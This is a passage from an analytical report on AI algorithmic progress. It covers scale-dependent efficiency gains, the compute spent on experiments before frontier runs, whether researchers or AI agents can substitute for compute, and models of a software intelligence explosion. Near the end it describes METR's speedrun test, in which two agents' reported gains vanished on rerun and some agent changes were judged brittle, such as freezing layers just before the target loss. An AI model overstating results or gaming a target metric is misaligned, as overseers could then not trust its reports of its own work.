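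An earlier version of the paper, summarised by MIT FutureTech, the group behind it, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It estimated a total gain of about 21,400-fold and attributed 91% of it to the two scale-dependent changes. The higher endpoint explains a factor of roughly 2.5 of the difference from the current estimate of 3,360-fold, and changes to the experiments and fits must explain the rest.

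#### What the experiments leave out

Gundlach and colleagues probably underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. They use a constant gain of 2 from the literature, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers with much larger gains, 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. The two papers disagree on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If the gain was 7, the total at 2023 levels would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, within a factor of 2 of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of it. But some of the recipes behind the larger gains came after 2023, so those gains may not belong in this total.

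Better data could make the scaling curve steeper, or it could help mostly in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a study that claims a tenfold gain for its best data set, although most older web data sets in that study are within a factor of 3 of one another. Forethought mentions a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many algorithms also become less useful at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described lots of ideas that look good at small scale and bad at large scale.

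Post-training is a bigger omission. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because training can only reward successes and small models often have none. Nobody has published a function f(C) for it, and Forethought considers the question deeply uncertain.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that a study of pre-training loss would have missed most of what improved its models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pre-training loss of its models on its own test data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If so, OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger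 GPT-4.5. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison, and OpenAI says the test set is small.

There is a good case that the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is larger in larger training runs, and a reasonable case that the same is true of mixture-of-experts models. For the methods behind recent reasoning models, this is mostly a guess.

### Who benefits from a steeper curve

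A steeper curve favours developers with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms have increased efficiency only about 20-fold since 2012, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from ten years of better chips. The same published methods made training at the frontier thousands of times more efficient. In the terms of the first section, these methods have a small access effect at modest levels of ability and a large performance effect at the highest levels.

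Gains that grow with scale also give developers a reason to spend more. In the simple budget model from the third section, an ordinary saving leaves the best budget unchanged if a model's value rises with the logarithm of effective compute. A method with a steeper scaling curve raises it. Measured against an LSTM, 1% more compute for a Transformer raises effective compute by 1.4% (0.093 divided by 0.067), so a developer that switched to Transformers should have increased its training budget by a factor of 1.4. Any further increase would need another method with a steeper curve. This can't explain budgets that grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, but better methods can raise spending even where customers' willingness to pay would not.

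### Progress compared with what?

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method in the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the trend for notable models. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

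The models are the same in both comparisons, and the 63% can continue without any new inventions. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens whenever developers use more compute, and this counts as algorithmic progress when LSTMs are the baseline. An analyst could measure rapid progress every year even if developers gained nothing over the methods they already had.

The figure of exactly zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2. If that gain grows with compute, as the papers Forethought cites suggest, the comparison with dense Transformers would also show growth, though probably less than 63%.

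Some estimates in the second section fit a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute. These compare runs at a single level of ability, so they need no assumption about the slope, but the result may not apply to higher levels. Other estimates use an equation with one yearly gain for all models, which assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. If it isn't, the equation may count some of the effect of larger runs as progress over time.

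Forethought used the earlier version's numbers to estimate the size of the effect. With compute rising as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months and reached 21,400 times that of LSTMs. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months and reached 155 times. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so progress since then at fixed compute would look much slower still.

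### Davidson's reply

The size of this effect matters most for the question of whether AI systems could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that past progress overstates what developers could achieve without larger runs. He argues that the overstatement is small if, as he thinks, AI companies measure progress by comparing each new model with their own methods from a year or less before, rather than with older architectures such as LSTMs.

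His example uses made-up numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to work out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, the compute it used in 2025. Davidson supposes that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

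Davidson made up the drop from 3.3 to 2.5, but the measured curves suggest it is about the right size. If the advantage of 2026 methods over 2025 methods grew with compute as steeply as that of Transformers over LSTMs, using a third of the compute would shrink the gain from 3.3 to about 2.2. That is a fairly pessimistic case, because Gundlach and colleagues found no other design change with so large a difference in slope. The distortion is small when each year's methods are compared with the previous year's, because compute has grown only a few times over from one year to the next, whereas it has grown by many factors of ten between LSTMs and 2023 models.

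Small yearly differences add up, though. Over five years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain compounds to about 400-fold, and a 2.5-fold yearly gain to about 100-fold. Davidson's argument also relies on a guess about how companies calculate figures such as the rumoured tenfold yearly gains. He asks companies to publish the results of training models with their new methods at the previous year's compute, which would replace his invented 2.5 with a measured number.

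## How much compute does it take to find an efficiency gain?

Developers already run private tests much like the ones Davidson wants them to publish. Before using a new method in its largest run, a developer trains smaller models of several sizes with it to see whether the gain holds as models get larger. These tests use some of the experiment compute that takes up most of a research budget.

The development of multi-token prediction is partly public. The method trains a model to predict the next few tokens at every point in the text, instead of only the next one, so each passage gives the model more to learn from. Researchers at Meta published the method in April 2024 and found that it helped larger models more than smaller ones. By December, DeepSeek had tested its own version and used it to train DeepSeek-V3.

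In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated that Meta's tests of this idea used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek's used 1.74 × 10^23. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, according to Josephson, which is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation. The published tests of this one idea therefore used almost a fifth as much compute as the final run, and Barnett counts 17 ideas in the model.

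### From a small test to the final run

In a recorded conversation, the people who trained GPT-4.5 described how OpenAI prepares a large run. *GPT-4.5* is a page of annotated quotations from the conversation, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary of it. Both contain transcription errors, so their exact wording is less reliable than their general account.

Researchers first test an idea on a small model, because they have many ideas and most don't work. A small test rules out ideas that do nothing or that immediately make training unstable. But a bad idea can pass if the test text resembles the training text, because a change that only helps the model memorise will then look like a gain in ability. OpenAI's team said its best test material was the company's internal code, which it knows isn't public.

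Researchers then repeat the test at larger sizes. Suppose a method's compute-equivalent gain is 1.30 in runs of 10^21 FLOP, 1.15 in runs of 10^22 and 1.02 in runs of 10^23. The gain shrinks by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. If this continued, the gain would be about 0.80 in a final run of 10^25 FLOP, and the old method would do as well with 20% less compute. A gain may shrink like this when the method gives a small model something that a large model learns without help.

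An idea that survives testing still has to work alongside the others. According to Timewell, a company blog that retells the conversation, OpenAI started from GPT-4's setup, which it knew to be stable, and tested in steps whether new techniques kept working as the runs grew. Testing in steps makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem and to notice when two changes overlap, so that the second adds little to the first.

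Derisking runs are the last tests before the final run. OpenAI's team began this work about a year before training GPT-4.5 and did "a number of very large de-risking runs". The team was surprised by how differently parts of the design scaled.

Some problems appear only in very large runs because they depend on the number of chips. If one chip failed every 50,000 hours on average, a test on 64 chips would have about one failure a month. A run on 63,000 chips, the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, would have one every 48 minutes. OpenAI also had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters, which required changes to the software it had used for GPT-4. A test on a single machine can't show whether such software works.

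The final run can still reveal problems that every earlier test missed. During GPT-4.5's training, a bug caused a crash once every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers eventually traced it to a summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated. A 100-step test has about a 90% chance of missing a bug that occurs once in 1,000 steps.

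Including an unproven idea is riskier in a larger training run. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that frontier companies may therefore stick to proven recipes, while companies with less compute have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it.

The table below shows how the compute used in this process might add up for a final run of 10^25 FLOP. All the numbers are invented.

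| Stage | Ideas tested | FLOP per test | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 100 | 10^21 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Ten times larger | 20 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 |
| A hundred times larger | 5 | 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Derisking run | 2, in one run | 10^24 | 10 × 10^23 |

The whole search uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18% of the final run, and produces two usable ideas. More than half of that compute goes to the derisking run. The small tests that first showed the two successful ideas were promising use 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the total.

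### What lets developers test small

Developers can't test every idea at full size, so they need to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Scaling laws let them predict the loss. Researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, fit a curve to each method's results, and compare the curves at the size of the final run. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said a predictable test loss is one of the two defining characteristics of the GPT models. When GPT-4.5 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz of the Big Technology newsletter that the model was the point "that lies at that next order of magnitude".

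The measurements have to be precise, because most gains are small. Josephson quotes Amodei as writing that frontier companies regularly find compute-equivalent gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. With the exponent of 0.1 used in the first section, a gain of 1.2 reduces the loss above the floor by only 1.8%, and a gain of 2 reduces it by 6.7%. Two runs of the same method can differ slightly because they start from different random parameters, so researchers may have to repeat a test to detect a small gain. Small gains are still worth finding, because ten gains of 1.2 multiply to about 6 if they don't overlap.

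A small run can also be limited by different things than a large one. OpenAI's team said it was mostly limited by compute up to GPT-4, but in some respects by data from GPT-4.5 on. A small test has more text than it needs, so a method that helps a model learn more from each passage may look useless there even if it would help the largest run.

Researchers must also choose settings before each run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The best learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one, and training the large model fifty times to find a better rate would take too much compute. So a good idea can fail at a larger size simply because its learning rate is wrong.

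Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a set of rules called muP (maximal update parametrisation) to deal with this. A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each value is a sum over the values from the layer before, so the same small adjustment to every parameter changes the sum more in a wider network. muP sets each layer's starting parameters and learning rate according to the width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. The best learning rate then stays roughly the same as the network gets wider, so researchers can find it on a small model.

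Yang, Hu and colleagues used a method called muP to apply settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the search for settings used 7% as much compute as training the larger model. The theory behind muP mainly concerns model width, though. Much longer training or different data can still change the best settings, so developers also need tests at intermediate sizes.

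### What 36 successful ideas cost

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the compute used in papers that introduced ideas developers later adopted. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper, including the comparison models. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips where the paper gave enough information. Some figures came from the papers' authors.

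The table shows seven of his estimates. The last column converts each into a cost, assuming 30% utilisation and the rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour quoted in the first section.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which cuts rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | $23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $100 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | $350 |
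| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,600 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $310,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, Meta's tests | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $990,000 |

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, such as splitting a model across many chips, so researchers can check that the results are right without training a model to the end. They may still need a lot of chips for a short time. One of the nine used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s combined.

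Among the other 27, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Barnett estimates that computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the trend. The researchers also nearly doubled their spending each year.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the typical project in Barnett's list has shrunk by about half each year relative to them. This is some evidence against the view that finding efficiency gains requires experiments nearly as large as the largest run.

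#### Two caps on research

Barnett then considered two limits on compute, a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2 and a cap on hardware equal to eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

If training GPT-2 took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, eight H100s at 30% utilisation could do the same amount of computation in about a week. In a year, a research group with that hardware could use about 50 times GPT-2's training compute.

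Most of the innovations that fit under the cap on operations are also older ones. By the same figure for GPT-2, 16 of the 22 innovations from before 2023 fit under the cap, but only 3 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024 do. Two of those three used negligible compute. If later methods need larger experiments, a cap at that level would block a much larger share of innovations now than the overall half suggests.

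The hardware figures are less complete, because Barnett found the chip speed for only 23 of the 36 projects. Thirteen of those 23 clearly fit within eight H100s. Most of the missing projects are large ones from 2022 onwards. Meta's tests of multi-token prediction, for example, would take eight H100s about five years. But a few of the missing projects would take eight H100s less than two months, and counting them brings the total back to nearly half of the 36.

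### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's estimates cover only published experiments. They exclude ideas that failed and early attempts at the ones that worked, so he calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The compute researchers needed could be lower than his estimates, because a group short of chips might have found the same gains with smaller or fewer runs.

A rough check suggests that published experiments leave out much of the compute used. DeepSeek itself developed five of the entries for DeepSeek-V3, and the published experiments for those five used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% as much as the model's final run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, experiments cost between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much as final runs. If the ratio was similar at DeepSeek, the published experiments were only 2% to 5% of its total. The real share could be about twice that, because the ratios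 are in dollars and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they perform fewer operations per dollar.

The list also benefits from hindsight. The 2019 paper on RMSNorm reported experiments that would cost about $350 today, but those experiments didn't show that the method would work in a model the size of Llama 3. Other people showed that later in larger runs, which Barnett's estimate for RMSNorm doesn't include. A developer reading the 2019 literature couldn't tell which of many promising methods would last, and had to pay to test several of them.

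Checking a published idea can take more compute than developing it. OpenAI's original experiments on fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to fill a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2022. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test the method again in 2024.

Barnett's list covers only pre-training and open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have used much larger experiments to find methods that they kept secret. When he wrote, post-training usually took much less compute than pre-training, so its experiments may have needed less compute too. He warns that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

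### If compute stopped growing

Barnett and Josephson disagree about whether export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, will slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett expects little effect, because those countries already have enough hardware for the kind of experiments he lists. Josephson expects a slowdown, because he attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain so far to scale-dependent innovations, which developers need large runs to discover and confirm.

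Barnett and Josephson count different things. Barnett gives every idea equal weight, so a trick for making chips run faster counts as much as the Transformer. Josephson weights ideas by their gains. But the Transformer is by far the largest gain, and its inventors' published experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. It already beat its rivals at that scale. Raising its gain from 20–50 times to several hundred times took growing amounts of compute.

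Chinchilla scaling fits Josephson's argument better, because it only helps in larger runs and Hoffmann and colleagues used about 70 times GPT-2's compute to establish it. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have prevented that work, but it would also have prevented anyone from training a model large enough to benefit much from it.

Anson Ho notes that companies with a lot of compute, such as Google and OpenAI, produced many of the most notable innovations, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. That doesn't show that each discovery needed their compute, because these companies also pay the highest salaries and attract many of the best researchers.

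#### A freeze at today's level

If compute stopped growing, developers would still have the chips they already own. The rough estimate in the fourth section put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at 57 million chip-days. If 90% of that went to experiments at 15% utilisation, those experiments used about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The median compute used to develop the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so OpenAI could have run around 5,000 projects of that size in a year.

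Barnett projects that the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continues. A company limited to OpenAI's 2024 compute could then run about 660 such projects a year, which is still a lot but only an eighth as many as four years earlier. These projects don't include failures or follow-up tests.

The effect of the drop depends on why published experiments have been growing. If researchers are using more compute because the easy ideas are gone and the remaining ones have benefits that are only visible in larger runs, a freeze would mean fewer discoveries each year. But they may be using more just because they have more chips. Barnett finds that projects with faster hardware used more operations, and thinks extra hardware explains at least part of the growth. Under a freeze, he expects researchers to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for methods that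 suit smaller models.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took less than a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on slower chips. But 12 of the 17 innovations Barnett counts in DeepSeek-V3 came from outside the company, several of them from developers with far more compute. DeepSeek is sometimes treated as proof that scarcity leads to invention, but its success shows what one company can do with few chips while others keep experimenting on a large scale. A worldwide freeze would also affect the developers DeepSeek learned from.

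A freeze would also remove one reason for experiments. Much of the derisking described earlier tests whether a method will work in a run larger than any before it. If the largest run stayed the same size, developers would already have experience at that size. But the gains from scale-dependent methods they already use would stop growing, and in Forethought's calculation, algorithmic efficiency took nearly twice as long to double when compute stayed fixed. Progress would probably slow noticeably without stopping, though nobody has measured by how much.

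#### Slower growth

Growth in compute is more likely to slow than to stop completely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting chips takes almost no time. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns on one stage before they pay for the next. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at 2.2 times a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

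The forecast is for a company's total compute. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold each year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that compute. Experiments could then run short of compute well before the total stopped growing. The table starts with 100 units of research compute, of which final runs take 10.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
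|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, growing 2.2 times a year | 100 | 220 | 484 | 1,065 |
| Final runs, growing 5 times a year | 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Left for experiments | 90 | 170 | 234 | None |

Experiment compute nearly doubles in the first year but grows by only 38% in the second. By the third year, the final runs need more than the whole budget, so a developer would have to slow the growth of those runs before then or leave too little compute for the experiments that make larger runs worthwhile.

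Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to lead to fewer or smaller experiments and therefore fewer new methods, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for the slower growth.

So far, the largest companies haven't slowed down. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, both faster than the 2.2 in the forecast, though higher prices may explain part of this. Both are also growing faster than the supply of new chips, so a company can only keep this up by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year.

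## Can more researchers or AI agents replace experiment compute?

A developer that runs short of compute for experiments could try to compensate by adding researchers or AI agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Either might have better ideas, design tests that need fewer chips, or stop hopeless tests earlier. Experiments take up most of the research compute at every company with an estimate, so the search for efficiency gains can become cheap only if this extra thought can replace a large part of them. If it can't, finding further savings will keep requiring more chips, even as training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper.

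### What ten times as many researchers would add

Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity production function. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research (labour), K the compute for experiments, and Y the speed of algorithmic progress, with each set to 1 at today's level:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight of compute, α, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, a unit of labour always replaces the same amount of compute. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Below 0, the inputs are complements, and if compute is fixed, adding labour cannot raise Y above a certain limit.

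If ρ = −0.4, the weights are equal and compute is fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast. The bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−0.4 = 0.699, and 0.699^−2.5 is 2.4. Unlimited labour would make progress at most 5.7 times as fast, because the second term disappears and leaves 0.5^−2.5. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
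|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 35 | 323 | No ceiling |

The exponent matters little for the first tenfold increase and a great deal after that.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which the third section applied to AI and other goods. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Epoch AI used σ = 0.7 (ρ ≈ −0.4) to argue that AI-driven progress on a fixed stock of chips would soon fizzle out. That value is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

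### Estimates from company budgets

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can replace experiment compute. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

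The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to staff over those years. Compute per employee rose by more than its relative price fell. The estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that when the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes. If companies had given each employee only a little more compute, their spending would have shifted towards wages, which would have suggested that the two are hard to substitute for each other.

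Because a chip-hour supports less research as models grow, Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments at near-frontier scale.

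The estimate of −0.10 rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, because research compute is the outcome they are trying to explain, so the very close fit (R² of 0.98) is poor evidence that the specification is right. They admit that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

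The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes all its checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but a value below 1 means that researchers and compute are complements. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of over 300 times today's speed, which for most purposes is hardly different from no ceiling.

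Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The best test would be for companies to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that is expensive. They propose a cheaper test that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

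### Is AI research like a factory?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from manufacturing overstate the compute bottleneck. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI agents might increase research labour a thousandfold or more. Estimates also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because industries need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking agents might reorganise research in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of −0.4, but an estimate of −0.1 would be no safer to extrapolate to such a large increase in labour.

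The estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labour gives only 5.7 times, so that guess and that exponent can't both be right. The survey is weak evidence against the exponent, though, because it had only eight respondents and no company has tried this.

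The most important disagreement is over what is scarce. Forethought points out that researchers need experiments, and that algorithmic progress lets the same chips run more of them. A sceptic can reply that only tests near the size of the largest runs count, and that better methods don't increase their number because developers use those methods in their largest runs too. Forethought answers that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such tests as the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Barnett's catalogue, in which published experiments shrank relative to the largest runs, supports this answer.

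This is good evidence that near-frontier tests are not strictly necessary. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because leading companies' staff and compute both grew quickly throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year.

Forethought also argues that researchers have several routes to better AI and need only one that isn't limited by compute. They might learn to extrapolate from tiny experiments, improve the software around a finished model, or collect better data. However, a method that researchers find using little compute may still need a large training run to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until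 the developer uses more training compute. They add that the real limit may be less strict, because a developer with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that suit smaller runs, as Barnett also expects.

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In the table, the results for those two values differ by a factor of three at a thousand times the labour. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

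Replacing experiment compute with AI labour may not make research cheap, because AI agents also run on chips. In one of Forethought's examples, enough agents could in principle replace compute completely by doing an experiment's arithmetic themselves. Working through the sums token by token would use far more compute than running the experiment, and Forethought doesn't suggest anyone would do this. AI labour saves money only when an agent's thinking avoids experiments that cost more than the thinking.

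### When progress speeds itself up

Even with no shortage of compute, progress could slow down because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu combine both effects in one equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort (the Y of the earlier formula), and θ is a constant. A low φ means that each advance makes the next proportional gain harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The return to research effort is

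r = λ / (1 − φ)

If research effort grows by 1% a year, efficiency eventually grows by r% a year.

Suppose AI agents do all the research, and a method that doubles efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many agents. Research effort then doubles whenever efficiency does. If r is above 1, the extra agents more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12 and λ is 1.

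| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within 41 months. No one expects that literally, because real algorithms have limits, but the term "software intelligence explosion" refers to a long series of ever-faster doublings on the same hardware.

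Whitfill and Wu show that when research also needs experiments, r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion needs φ above 1, meaning that every advance makes the next proportional gain easier. They consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

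The step from better training to more agents is also an assumption, since cheaper training doesn't always make a model cheaper to run.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, directly compared human and AI effort on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest described in the second section. It measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

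METR first estimated the cost of the human work. The contest's 82 records up to April 2026 together gave a 33-fold speed-up. Two prolific contributors told METR that six of their records, a combined 9.8% improvement, had taken them about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for the six records it could check. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. By the same method, it estimated that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

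The cost of a 1% gain was about $200 in the early records, when contestants mostly copied known techniques. It then rose to about $2,500 and stayed near that level while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Taken at face value, the flat cost would mean that ideas weren't getting harder to find and that r was very large. METR doubts the cost would stay flat over a wider range.

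METR then had six AI models try to improve on record 78, a run of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and its experiments. METR reran the claimed improvements more than 40 times to rule out luck.

The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported disappeared in the reruns, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Gains of this size match one or two typical human contributions. Additional spending helped less and less, which METR attributes to agents finding the easy improvements but not the harder ones. If so, running the same agent twice won't double the gain.

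The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's were good enough to include. He liked how GPT-5.5 reorganised the program's data loading, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss.

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain costs a human $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, for example by leaving out the published research that contributors built on, so the true horizons may be higher. Record 78 also included some improvements that agents had already made, which left fewer easy ones. The test covers agents working alone, and a human with an agent might do much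 better than either alone. It also predates GPT-6 Astra.

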